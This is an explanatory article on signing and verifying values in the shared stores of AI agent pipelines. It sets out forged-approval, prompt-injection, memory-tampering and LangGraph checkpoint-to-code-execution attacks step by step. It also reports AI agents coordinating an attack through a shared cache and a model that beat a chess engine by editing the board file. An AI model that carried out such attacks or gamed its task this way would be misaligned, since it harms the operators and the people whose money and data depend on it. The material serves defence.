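# Signing and verifying values in the shared stores of AI agent pipelines

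## How agents act on values in a shared store

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program, called the *runtime*, that lets the model act. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text, with no side effects and no state kept between calls. The runtime sends the model instructions and input and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool request, such as a database query or a bank transfer, the runtime runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. The runtime also holds the passwords and keys. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare this arrangement to an operating system, where programs reach files and networks only through a fixed set of calls. When an agent pays an invoice, conventional software moves the money in response to a request written by the model.

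Companies often split a job among several agents in a pipeline. The agents can pass work to one another in direct messages, but many pipelines instead use a *shared store*, which is a database, cache, queue or file area that several agents read and write. One agent leaves a value there, and another finds it later and acts on it. Neither has to know where the other runs or whether it is currently running. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, trace the pattern to stigmergy, the biologists' word for the way termites coordinate nest building through the traces they leave.

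A shared store can become a communication channel without anyone planning it. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments turned a shared cache of software packages into a message board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

A *record* is one stored value and its descriptive fields. The *writer* is the agent or service that stores the record, and a *reader* is an agent or service that fetches it and may act on it.

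### An invoice pipeline

Take a company that pays its suppliers with three agents and one Redis store. Redis is a database that runs in memory, keeps each value under a name, and returns the value to any client that may log in and ask for that name. An ordinary run goes like this:

1. A PDF invoice from Halden Paper arrives by email, and the pipeline gives it run number 4812. The invoice reader's runtime extracts the text and passes it to the model. The model replies with a supplier and an amount, and the runtime stores both under `run:4812:invoice`.
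2. The checker's runtime fetches that record and the matching purchase order. Its model compares the two, finds that both show 40 boxes for €1,840, and replies that the invoice is in order. The runtime writes the word `approved` under `run:4812:approval`.
3. The payer has been asking Redis for `run:4812:approval` every ten seconds and getting an empty reply. This time it gets `approved`.
4. The payer's runtime fetches the supplier and the amount, looks up Halden Paper's bank account in the company's supplier list, sends €1,840, and writes `paid` under `run:4812:payment` so that the next poll does not pay again.

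The checker and the payer never communicate. Everything the payer has to go on is eight letters under an agreed name.

Now suppose that the invoice is for €18,400 and no purchase order matches it. Someone at the supplier has obtained the Redis password, perhaps from a stray configuration file or through a flaw in the agent software. While the checker's model is still working, this outsider connects to Redis and writes `approved` under `run:4812:approval`. At its next poll, the payer reads the same value that the checker would have written to approve the invoice, and sends €18,400. Twenty seconds later the checker finishes and writes `rejected`, which is too late to stop the transfer and overwrites the forged value. The store now holds `rejected` and the payer's own `paid`, with no record of what triggered the payment.

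No program malfunctioned in this run, and no model made an error in judgment. The outsider needed access only to the store the payer reads from, not to the payer or the bank.

### Ways a stored value sets off an action

The payer *polls*, meaning it checks the store repeatedly until the value appears. Other pipelines keep a queue in the store, and a worker takes the next entry and carries it out. A forged entry is then enough to make the worker do a job, without any change to a flag. Forgery in a queue can also stop work. In *Trust No Sender*, the coding agent Bob (2026) describes several of its own sessions running in parallel on one SQLite database (a database in a single file), where a session claims a task by writing a row. The first claim succeeds and later ones are refused, so anyone who can write a claim in another session's name can keep a task from getting done.

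Some stores and message brokers push changes to readers, which react as soon as a notification arrives. In this arrangement, usually called *publish-subscribe*, readers subscribe to a topic and receive whatever anyone publishes there. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) treats such message pools as the de facto shared memory of many multi-agent frameworks. A published value can take effect very quickly. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on a home-automation system in which three agents coordinated entirely through a broker for MQTT, a messaging protocol common in smart-home devices. The device's change was confirmed about 117 milliseconds on average after the command was published, too soon for a person watching the messages to intervene.

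Cached tool results are easier to overlook because people don't usually think of them as commands. An agent runs a slow or costly check once, stores the result, and relies on it from then on. *When Child Inherits* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a shared file starts with the value `SAFE`, a compromised subagent modifies it, and the main agent continues to use its own cached view. When rechecking is slow or costly, an agent may keep relying on a stale `VERIFIED_SAFE` long after what it described has changed. The invoice pipeline could easily acquire a value like this, such as a cached "supplier verified" that lets the checker skip a step.

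Long jobs also save their progress so that they can resume after a crash. A saved state that places run 4812 just after the approval step sends the runtime straight to payment, even if no approval took place. Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that all three loaded a forged transcript record as a message from the user when they resumed a session. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that checkpoints in LangGraph, a popular agent framework, may not show which agent made which change. Their catalogue of threats was largely produced by a generative model and then reviewed by experts, so the warning is a reason to inspect one's own checkpoints but weak evidence about anyone else's.

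Finally, the runtime fetches memory, meaning notes from earlier sessions, and inserts it into the model's input. These notes affect the agent because the model reads them, not because any code checks for a particular word.

### Flags and text

The payer checks the value with a line of ordinary code, roughly "if the value equals `approved`, pay". A *flag* is a value that code compares with a fixed word like this. It has few possible effects, and a forger who can write the right word gets the same effect every time.

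Any sentence in text that a model reads may sway the model, and the effect can be any action for which the agent has a tool. *Prompt injection* is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because, as Leong (2026) explains in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), stored memory and tool output all enter the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If an attacker writes a note in memory and labels it as coming from an administrator, the label enters as part of that same sequence and does not prove who wrote the note.

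In Leong's tests, the success rate of forged text varied enormously with the set-up. In one fixed scenario with a permissive system prompt, a forged memory record led GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro to call a tool that deletes all files in all 150 trials per model. Without the forged claim of authority, the rates were 0%, 36% and 62% respectively. With 50 different wordings on 29 model endpoints, the average was 1.21% under the counting rule that Leong fixed in advance, and 20.2% if every delete call counts. The claim of authority may not have been what mattered most, since all ten endpoints in a separate test carried out a casual request that gave a reason and claimed no authority. The success of forged text therefore depends on the wording, the model and the system prompt, while the success of a forged flag does not.

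Evidence from Abrahamsson and colleagues suggests that a model in the payer's place might use a value even if it has no author. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store that the instructions described as private scratch space, though all four agents shared it. Entries did not name an author. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's half to finish. When the researchers placed the missing half in the store beforehand, all four models they tested found and used it. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 100 of 100 agents did so in each of two independently built versions of the experiment.

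The planted numbers were correct, so the result shows that a missing author did not stop the models from using them, but not whether they would have accepted wrong numbers. One incident in the same study suggests they might not have. Two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their answers under the same name, `eighth_term`. The agent that had written 52 came back, found 77, noted that the stored value was wrong and submitted 52. It could do this because it had worked out the answer itself. The payer is more like the agents with half a calculation, because it holds no purchase orders and cannot redo the check.

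Records often mix values that code reads with values that a model reads, and a forger can use either kind. For example, the checker might store `approved` in one field for the payer's code and a remark such as "second delivery, see March order" in another for the payer's model.

### The connection and the record

The company in the example requires a password for Redis and runs every connection over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used for secure web pages, but neither measure helps the payer.

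In the forged run, the outsider logs in over one connection and writes the word, and the payer later logs in over another and fetches it. TLS on the payer's connection shows that the payer is talking to the company's Redis server and that nobody altered the reply on its way. It shows nothing about the outsider's connection, which closed before the payer's poll began. The password shows only that each of them knew it. *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, likewise says that transport encryption stops protecting a message as soon as it lands in a queue, and that the receiver cannot see a change made between delivery and use. Its companion page, *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, puts systems that rely on transport encryption alone at the lowest of five maturity levels and lists signed messages at the third.

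AWS makes an exception for direct traffic between agents inside one zone of trust, where it considers an authenticated, encrypted connection typically sufficient. That seems right, since the receiver acts on the data while the sender is still connected. Shared stores lack this property by design, because their main appeal is that the writer and reader need not be active at the same time.

The store itself can restrict who writes each value. If each agent has its own Redis login and only the checker's login may write approvals, the outsider with the invoice reader's password cannot write one. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a draft specification for agents that report their status to a common server, says the server must reject an event whose agent name does not match the login, unless it comes from a component with explicit permission to report on others. Where no single server checks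 logins, the draft recommends signing the events. Separate logins are well worth having, but the payer still depends on the store's configuration, its administrators, and anyone who can edit its files or restore its backups. Many systems don't have separate logins. Nguyen and colleagues describe teams that give all agents one login for convenience, so the access logs attribute every operation to that login.

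A simpler idea is to add a field, `written_by: checker`, but the outsider can type that too. In Bob's database, the name of the claiming session was free text from the caller, so any session could enter any name. Zhan and colleagues found the same weakness. They audited 100 commands from their own cooperating agents, and every one had a sender, a time and an identifier. They then sent messages with a false sender, messages with no sender and copies of old messages, and the broker accepted them all, which showed that the audited records were complete only because the agents had behaved well.

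The same gap can also block legitimate users. After some obviously forged messages on the testbed, one agent could not tell forged traffic from real, so it treated the whole channel as compromised and refused its operator's commands. A human administrator had to confirm the commands over Telegram.

### Hashes, tags and signatures

The payer lacks evidence that stays with the record and that the outsider cannot produce. Cryptography provides two kinds of such evidence, both based on the hash or closely related ideas.

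A *hash* is a short fingerprint of some data. The same data always gives the same hash, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice find other data with the same hash. Two researchers in Abrahamsson and colleagues' group built the experiment separately, and each emailed the other a hash of the files before they exchanged results, so neither could adjust the results afterwards unnoticed. This worked because the hash was in the other researcher's mailbox. A hash stored in Redis next to the value would be useless, because computing one takes no secret and the outsider could write both `approved` and its hash.

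A *message authentication code* (MAC) computes a short *tag* from the message and a secret key. A reader with the same key recomputes the tag and compares the two. Someone without the key cannot make a valid tag, and any change they make to the message invalidates the existing one. HMAC is the standard MAC built from a hash function, and Bob adopted it for task claims. However, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. According to *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), a valid HMAC shows that some holder of the key produced it. If all three invoice agents hold the same key, a valid tag on the approval rules out the outsider, but the invoice reader could still have made it.

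A *public-key signature* uses a pair of keys. The writer makes the signature with a private key that it never shares, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. *MemLineage* (2026), a design for protecting agent memory, gives each user, agent or host its own pair and keeps the public keys in a list on the machine. If a signature fails the check, the system drops the entry. If the checker had such a pair, the payer could verify its approvals but not forge them. To *sign* a record can mean attaching either a tag or a public-key signature.

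### Four questions about a stored value

Signing helps with some of what the payer needs to know and not with the rest, so it pays to keep four questions apart.

An outsider might leave the checker's approval in place but change the amount in `run:4812:invoice` from €1,840 to €18,400. If a tag or signature covers the amount, verifying it will reveal the change.

Agents need to check who wrote a value, because an intact record from the wrong writer is still wrong. This can happen without an attack. Khan (2026) reports in *S-Bus* that the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen do not track which agent owns a piece of shared state. In Khan's test, four agents writing to one shared entry at the same time silently overwrote one another in all 20 trials. Checking who wrote a value requires a key that belongs to one writer and a rule about what that writer may write.

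*Is it current?* The outsider could copy the checker's signed approval and put it back after the checker has withdrawn it. Presenting an old but validly signed record as current is called a *replay*, and checking the signature doesn't detect it. Values can also become outdated without an attacker. In Khan's example, two agents read version 3 of a database description, a third agent replaces it with version 4 for a different database system, and the first two finish their work for the wrong system without any error message. Bob's sessions had a related problem while adding HMAC to their task claims. Two of them saw that the job was unclaimed, and both did it.

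A signed value can still be false. The checker may have misread the purchase order, or a sentence hidden in the invoice may have caused its model to approve it. The checker's runtime will sign the approval either way. The Agent Status Protocol draft acknowledges that a compromised agent could report a false state, and it requires states set by operators or guardrails (separate components that enforce limits on the agents) to override what an agent reports about itself.

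## Finding out who can write a false value

Before the company signs anything, it needs to know which stored values can set off a payment and who is in a position to fake them. An inventory will show this: a table of every value that agents act on, with its possible writers, its readers and the action that follows. Making one goes like this:

1. List every place where an agent reads something that another program could have written. The code is a better guide than the architecture diagram. Search it for reads from databases, caches, queues and files, then list the names that actually exist in each store and track down any that the search missed.
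2. For each entry, write down who *can* write it, which is usually a longer list than who should. It includes everyone with a working login, the store's administrators, anyone who can edit its files or restore a backup, and any other application on the same server.
3. Write down who reads the value, and whether code compares it with a fixed word or a model reads it as text.
4. Follow each read to the action. What will the runtime do next if the value is false and no person steps in?
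5. Rank the entries by the worst result: how much it would cost, whether anyone could undo it, and how long it would take someone to notice.

Deleting a value counts as writing it. If someone removes `paid` from `run:4812:payment`, the payer finds an approved invoice with no recorded payment at its next poll and pays Halden Paper a second time.

For the invoice pipeline, the table might look like this, with the worst results at the top:

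| Record | Should write it | Can write it | Reads it | What a false value does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account in the supplier list | Accounts staff | Anyone with an editing login for the list | Payer's code | Sends every payment for that supplier to the wrong account |
| `run:4812:approval` | Checker | Anyone with the Redis password | Payer's code | Pays an invoice that the checker never approved |
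| `run:4812:invoice` | Invoice reader | Anyone with the Redis password | Checker's model, payer's code | Changes the amount or the supplier, even after approval |
| Checker's remark to the payer | Checker | Anyone with the Redis password | Payer's model | Anything the payer has a tool for, if the model goes along |
| Purchase order | Purchasing staff | Anyone with an editing login for orders | Checker's model | Leads the real checker to approve a false invoice |
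| `run:4812:payment` | Payer | Anyone with the Redis password | Payer's code | Pays twice, or leaves the supplier unpaid |

The value in the top row isn't stored in Redis. Even a validly signed approval would send the money to the wrong place if someone had changed the bank account in the supplier list, so that list needs at least as much protection as the approval. The checker's remark is the hardest row to place because its effect depends on the payer's model.

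The inventory should include every place that one agent can write to and another reads from, even if nobody set it up for communication. Examples include build caches, log folders and shared temporary directories. After the incident with the shared package cache, Raftari (2026) argued in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that any store agents can write to across separate runs needs the same scrutiny as a channel built for messages.

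### Open stores and shared passwords

People get the "can write it" column wrong more often than any other, because there are several ways to produce a false value without being listed as a writer.

The simplest case is a store that accepts writes from strangers. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives typical examples in its entry *LangGraph* (2026): a Redis server that anyone on the network can reach with a weak password or none, a cache that other customers or services share, and an SQLite file that other programs have permission to change. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in bots built on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency. Many of these bots keep their memory in online storage, where one mistake in the permissions can let an outsider in.

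A shared password makes the list longer. The invoice reader opens attachments from strangers, which probably makes it the easiest of the three agents to take over. An attacker who takes it over can also write approvals, although the invoice reader has no reason to write them. Patlan and colleagues see the same danger wherever agents share a memory, since one compromised agent can overwrite what another will read. They cite an experiment in which a reasoning model beat the chess program Stockfish by editing the file that held the board, so that Stockfish read a hopeless position and resigned.

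### A search that returns a forged checkpoint

Someone with no login to the store can sometimes supply a false value too. The best-documented case involves the checkpoints that LangGraph saves so that a run can resume. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), published by the security firm Check Point, showed how an attacker could feed LangGraph a forged checkpoint through a search.

The attack works only if an application lets users search the history of a run and passes their search filter to LangGraph unchecked. It then takes five steps:

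1. A normal filter asks for checkpoints in which `user_id` is `alice`. LangGraph's SQLite component handled the value `alice` safely, as data. But it pasted the field name, `user_id`, straight into the text of the database query.
2. The attacker sends a field name containing a quotation mark. The database reads the quotation mark as the end of the name and treats the rest as part of the query. This is an *SQL injection*, named after the language of the query.
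3. The injected text adds an invented row to the search results. It has the same columns as a real checkpoint, including one for the saved state.
4. LangGraph turns the saved state in each row from bytes back into Python objects, a step that programmers call *deserialisation*. The storage format, msgpack, allows custom types. For one of these types, LangGraph's code took three items from the bytes (a software module, a function in that module and an argument), then loaded the module and called the function.
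5. The attacker's bytes name the function that runs operating-system commands, and the argument is a command. The server runs it.

If the invoice pipeline worked this way, the attacker would not need to forge an approval. The command would run with the runtime's access, which for the payer includes the bank.

The first four steps don't change the database. The forged checkpoint exists only in the search results, so the company could restrict write access perfectly, log every write and see nothing wrong. A tag or signature on each checkpoint would still expose the forgery, because the attacker has no key to make one. However, the runtime would have to check the tag or signature before step 4, because loading the checkpoint runs the command.

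The preconditions limit the danger considerably. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025), the injection affects applications that accept untrusted field names, not just untrusted values. An application that lets users type `alice` but sets `user_id` in its own code was therefore safe from this route. Porat adds that the vendor's hosted service was not vulnerable because it runs on a different database, PostgreSQL. LangGraph's maintainers fixed the injection on 10 December 2025, three weeks after Porat reported it, which was enough to break the attack chain.

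A related flaw, CVE-2026-27022, affects searches of checkpoints in Redis. Porat describes it as the same kind of injection, in the package `langgraph-checkpoint-redis`, but OSV's *CVE-2026-27022* places it in the JavaScript version of LangGraph and describes an injection into Redis's search language that lets a user bypass access controls. A team checking whether it is affected should use OSV's description, because it names the exact package and the two classes with the fault.

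### From write access to running code

The fault in step 4 is dangerous even without the injection, because anyone who can change stored checkpoints can plant the same bytes directly and wait for a run to resume. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), classes the fault as one that matters after a break-in. An attacker who can write to the store has already done serious damage, and the fault also lets them run code in the application and read its passwords and cloud credentials.

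That assessment is fair for a store that only administrators can write to. It is less reassuring for a pipeline in which all agents share one password, because every agent then always has the "privileged" access that the advisory describes.

The corrected version, LangGraph 1.0.10, leaves this flaw open by default. According to GitHub, it still rebuilds unfamiliar types and only logs a warning. To block them, the operator has to set `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true, which limits loading to a built-in list of safe types and any types the application declares. Some storage components do not support the application's own list, and LangGraph may then skip the restriction and give only a warning.

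LangGraph's cache had a comparable weakness, CVE-2026-27794. The cache keeps the results of slow steps so that an agent doesn't have to repeat them. When msgpack could not store a result, the cache fell back on pickle, a Python format that can run code on loading. According to OSV, an attack requires that the application has turned caching on, that at least one step uses it, and that the attacker can write to the cache. Developers choose the first two for speed, probably without considering that an attacker could use the cache to take over the program.

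CVE-2026-48775, published in June 2026, concerns checkpoints in a third format, JSON, and again requires an attacker who can change the stored bytes. It is at least the fourth flaw of its kind in the same LangGraph component since November 2025, counting an earlier fault in JSON loading described in *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Each fix addressed only one format or default. A check on who wrote the bytes, made before any decoding, would apply to all of these flaws.

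| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What it allows | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 (SQLite search) | Control of field names in a checkpoint search | An invented checkpoint in the results | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022 (Redis search) | Control of the search filter | Searches that get around access controls | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-28277 (msgpack) | Write access to checkpoints, or an injection that supplies one | Running code on loading | `langgraph` 1.0.10, with strict mode on |
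| CVE-2026-27794 (cache) | Write access to a cache in use | Running code on loading | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-48775 (JSON) | Write access to checkpoints | Running code on loading | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 |

Published sources give different information about some of these versions. For CVE-2026-28277, Porat gives `langgraph` 1.0.10 in one place and `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 in another, while OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* still has the sentence "No known patch is public." The maintainers' advisory is the better authority. For CVE-2026-48775, the CVE Program's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) lists both `langgraph` before 1.2.2 and `langgraph-checkpoint` before 4.1.1 as affected. Its description refers to the SQLite component, but the version numbers belong to the general one. GitLab's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) mentions only the general package. A team that runs at least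 `langgraph` 1.2.2 and `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 doesn't have to resolve these differences, but it should still confirm that strict mode is on.

### Tampering with stored history

A forged record can also do harm when software loads it correctly, because a model may treat it as true. ElizaOS, for example, keeps its entire conversation history, for all users and connected services, in one external database and adds parts of that history to the model's input. It keeps the keys to the cryptocurrency wallet away from the model, which can only request transfers through a plugin.

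Patlan and colleagues added a fake user message to the history of an ElizaOS agent on Cosmos, a family of blockchains, with an instruction to send all future transfers to the researchers' address. When a user then asked for an ordinary transfer to a named recipient, the agent sent the tokens to the researchers instead. The wallet keys stayed secret. In a second experiment, the researchers planted false history without any access to the database, through an ordinary chat message on Discord, and it later diverted transfers that users requested on X. Both experiments ran on test networks, where tokens have no monetary value.

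Warnings in the prompt did little against this. When the researchers marked text from X as untrusted data, the agent stopped obeying a plain request for money in a reply. But if the history showed the agent recently making a genuine transfer for the owner, none of the prompt-based defences they tried on X stopped a malicious request. The researchers attribute this to the model treating the new transfer as a continuation of the earlier one.

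They then built a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and placed the same malicious instructions either in tool results or in the agent's memory. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the attack through tool results almost never worked. The attack through memory succeeded in 55.1% of cases on the most advanced model they tested. All four models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentage is weak evidence about current ones. The gap between the two routes is more useful, since instructions in memory got past defences that stopped them in a tool result.

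### How models treat forged records

Leong has newer figures, on more models, for agents that can delete files. They come from the October 2026 version of the paper, which withdraws the first version's main claims. The rates mentioned earlier range from about 1% to 100%, and the reasons for this spread affect how much a company can rely on its model to spot a forgery.

The 100% comes from one fixed attack. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. The memory held a record with an instruction to preserve the files, and a forged record that named the directory to delete and had a long header presenting it as authoritative. Even without the header, Gemini-2.5-Pro followed the forged record and called the deletion tool more than half the time.

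The lower figures come from the test with 50 wordings, none of which named a directory. The models had to choose one, and most that deleted anything chose `/workspace`, the folder containing the protected `/workspace/project`. Leong's rule, fixed beforehand, counted a deletion only if the call named the protected path, so it gave only 1.21%. If calls on a parent folder count as well, the average is 12.9%. The 20.2% also includes calls aimed elsewhere, such as at a folder of temporary files.

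The middle rule seems the closest to what a file owner would care about, because deleting a folder usually deletes everything in it. But Leong chose it after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion. Two other models read what the agents wrote in 1,647 of the parent-folder trials, and in 94.4% of them both found a report that the workspace, a parent directory or all files were gone. The deletions were simulated, so the 12.9% measures what the agents asked to delete, not what a real disk would have lost.

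Results also varied widely between models. Under the middle rule, eight of the 29 models never made a call that counted, while GPT-4.1-mini made at least one for 46 of the 50 wordings. The rate was lower in another test, which used new wordings and a system prompt that forbade deletion. In that test, 15 models called the tool in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%), and one model made 120 of those calls. Because both the prompt and the wordings changed, the test does not show which one lowered the rate.

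An attacker can, however, choose the wording that works best. GPT-5.5 never deleted anything when the forged record was full of words like "override", but it made deletions in 84% of trials when the record calmly described routine maintenance and claimed no authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four such variations but followed the fourth, which made the instruction the third item in a dull list of tasks, in 69.3% of trials. An automated attacker needed no more than 50 queries to find a wording that got past GPT-4.1-mini's strongest prompt defence every time. The same method failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries.

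The tests were limited to harmless file deletions, and the models ran behind a gateway that could not confirm exactly which model version was running. Nobody has independently repeated the work.

### Why the runtime should do the checking

A company could respond to these figures by picking a model that resists and telling it to be careful, but the effect of such an instruction can depend on its wording. Leong tried asking models to inspect the record before acting. With one version of the instruction, GPT-4.1-mini expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in 6. With a longer version, which ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request, it expressed no doubt and deleted files in all 150. A company could test for a version that works, but the result might not last. Under the same conditions, GPT-4.1 called the tool in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's server configurations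 and in 16 of 74 on another, and customers do not choose which one they get.

Training works better than prompting. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on examples of tampered memory, which cut the attack's success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%. This is the best argument for a defence inside the model. However, the training examples were the same general kind as the test attacks, and the tasks took only a single step. A pipeline that pays thousands of invoices would also still lose a lot of money if 1.7% of forgeries succeeded.

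The model has only the text to go on, and a good forgery of the checker's remark can match a real one word for word, so even a very capable model cannot tell them apart. The runtime can distinguish them with a short calculation that tests whether the checker's key produced the tag, and the result does not depend on how persuasive the text is. In Leong's sandbox, a check of this kind stopped all 750 forged, altered, replayed and unsigned records before any model read them.

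For many of the entries in the table, only the runtime can refuse a false value. The payer's code compares the approval with a fixed word, and no model ever looks at it. A LangGraph checkpoint can run a command before the model receives any input.

### Attacks outside research

There is little public evidence that criminals have exploited these flaws. In March 2026, GitHub reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the msgpack flaw, and LangGraph's maintainers knew of no practical way to do so in existing deployments. Porat's chain does exploit it, but depends on an injection flaw that had been fixed three months earlier. GitLab reports no evidence of attacks through the JSON flaw.

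CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" for the SQLite injection, the msgpack flaw and the JSON flaw. These entries are limited evidence that the flaws had not been exploited. CISA assessed the JSON flaw 48 minutes after publication, according to timestamps in the CVE Program's record. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) shows that the msgpack flaw was also absent from CISA's separate list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

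With ElizaOS, real money moved only in an experiment by Patlan and colleagues, who asked an agent for funds in a reply on X and were paid on the main Ethereum network. This was plain prompt injection and involved no stored history. The researchers also mention an earlier case in which attackers changed the files that define an agent's character to make it promote fraudulent tokens. That is closer to a false write, but they describe it as a demonstration, so it may not have been a crime either.

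The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that they do not happen, because a false write can leave little trace. An investigator who looked at the store after the forged run of the invoice pipeline would probably suspect a bug in the payer. Because so little is known about how often anyone tries such an attack, the company cannot reliably rank its records by how likely they are to be attacked, so it ranks them in the inventory by the harm a false value would do.

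## Choosing keys that identify the writer

According to the company's inventory, only the checker should write `run:4812:approval`, but anyone with the Redis password can. If the record has to be signed, only someone who can use the key can produce one that passes verification. How many people and programs can do that depends on how the company distributes its keys, so the question for every arrangement is who could have produced a record that passes.

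With store access rules alone, anyone in the inventory's "can write it" column could have written the record, and the payer cannot narrow this down from the record itself. The rules are still useful after the company starts signing, because they can stop someone from deleting a record, which a signature cannot do.

### One MAC key for all agents

The easiest way to sign is to copy a single MAC key to all three runtimes. This prevents anyone who has only the Redis password from forging a signed value.

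However, the invoice reader also has the key, because it has to tag invoices. Suppose a malicious attachment exploits a flaw in its PDF software and gives an attacker control of its runtime:

1. The attacker copies the shared key from the runtime's memory or settings.
2. They write a record for run 4812 with the value `approved` and the checker's name in the `written_by` field.
3. They compute the HMAC of those fields with the shared key and attach it as the tag.
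4. They store the record under `run:4812:approval`.
5. The payer computes the HMAC again, gets the same 32 bytes, and sends €18,400.

The payer's check worked correctly, but a shared key identifies only the group that holds it. Covering the writer's name with the tag doesn't help, because the attacker chose the name before computing the tag. The checker would have produced the same tag for the same fields, so an investigator could not tell later which of them wrote the value.

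The vendor of KnowledgeDeliver, a learning platform common in Japan, made this mistake on a larger scale. *Exploitation of KnowledgeDeliver via ViewState Deserialization Vulnerability* (Sugiyama, Revelant and Potaczek, 2026) reports that every customer received the same configuration file with the same secret keys. Anyone who got the keys from one installation could forge signed data for any other installation on the internet. In late 2025, an attacker used the flaw to take over a customer's server.

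Giving each agent its own MAC key does not identify the writer if the readers hold copies of the keys. In Bob's task claims, each session has its own secret in a file, but a reader checks a claim by recomputing the HMAC with the claimant's secret, so every session that can check a claim can also forge one. The code looks for a secret in an environment variable before the file, so if someone sets that variable for the whole machine, all the sessions share one key.

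### A MAC key for each pair

The checker and the payer can instead share a MAC key that no other agent has, so the invoice reader can no longer forge an approval. Only the checker or the payer can make a tag that is valid under that key. Because the payer doesn't write approvals, it can attribute any approval with a valid tag to the checker.

Records from the checker to the payer should use a different key from records from the payer to the checker. With a single key for both, someone could take a record that the payer wrote for the checker and present it to the payer as the checker's work, unless the tag also covers the writer's name and the payer checks that name.

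The number of keys grows quickly. If ten agents all read and write, each writes to nine others, so they need 10 × 9 = 90 directional keys. Each agent holds 18 of these, nine for writing and nine for reading. An eleventh agent would add 20 keys to the total. A record for nine readers also needs nine tags. HMAC with SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte tags, so the nine take up 288 bytes.

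The invoice pipeline is much smaller and needs only four keys. The invoice reader shares one with the checker and another with the payer, the checker shares one with the payer, and the payer keeps a fourth, unshared key for its `paid` records. Only one component reads the approval, so it needs only one tag. Pairwise keys are a good choice for a pipeline of this size.

They have two drawbacks that don't depend on the number of agents. If the company adds an auditing agent next year, none of the old records will have a tag that it can check. The payer also cannot prove to anyone else who wrote a record. If an auditor asks why the company paid €18,400, the payer's runtime can produce an approval with a valid tag, but the payer could have made that tag itself, so the auditor still doesn't know whether the checker approved the invoice.

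### A public-key signature for each writer

If each writer signs with its own private key, only someone able to use the checker's private key could have produced a valid approval. A new auditing agent can use the matching public key to check every old record and to tell the checker's approvals from anything the payer made up.

Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces a 64-byte signature regardless of the number of readers. That is the length of two HMAC tags, so it takes less space than pairwise tags when there are three or more readers. The space saved hardly matters, since with nine readers it is 224 bytes per record, or 224 MB for a million records. Signatures also need fewer keys. Ten agents need ten key pairs, and an eleventh adds one. This saving matters more, because someone has to create, distribute and replace each key.

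Speed is no longer a reason to avoid signatures. *MemLineage* gives median times of about 27 microseconds to make an Ed25519 signature and 81 microseconds to check one on a single processor core. Both delays are negligible for the payer, which polls every ten seconds.

To do the same job as a signature with less computation, a MAC would have to be one short tag that all readers could check and that no group of readers could forge to fool another. Boneh, Durfee and Franklin (2001) proved in *Lower Bounds for Multicast Message Authentication* that anyone who built such a MAC would in effect have built a signature scheme.

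The proof turns the MAC into a signature scheme. Suppose there are 1,000 readers, each with its own key, and the tag has only 920 bits. The signer tosses a coin for each reader and publishes the keys of those who get heads. A tag counts as a valid signature if all the published keys accept it. A forger knows the published keys, so a forged signature breaks the MAC only if at least one secret key also accepts it. Each possible tag is accepted by one particular set of keys. There are at most 2^920 tags but 2^1000 possible sets, so the chance that some tag is accepted by exactly the published keys is at most 1 in 2^80. In every other case, a forged signature also fools a reader whose key is still secret, which breaks the MAC that was assumed to be secure.

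For *n* readers and a tag of *n* − *m* bits, the conversion adds at most 1/2^*m* to a forger's chance of success. Boneh and colleagues consider *m* = 80 sufficient. They conclude that a practical short MAC for many readers is unlikely without an unexpected advance in signature design.

The result doesn't apply directly to ten agents, because it concerns tags with fewer bits than there are readers. With nine readers, such a tag would have fewer than nine bits, and anyone could guess it. The case against pairwise MACs in a small pipeline therefore rests on the practical problems with keys, late readers and auditors. Boneh and colleagues considered proof to third parties unnecessary for a broadcaster, but a company that sends money based on a stored record will probably want it.

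### Signing services and trust zones

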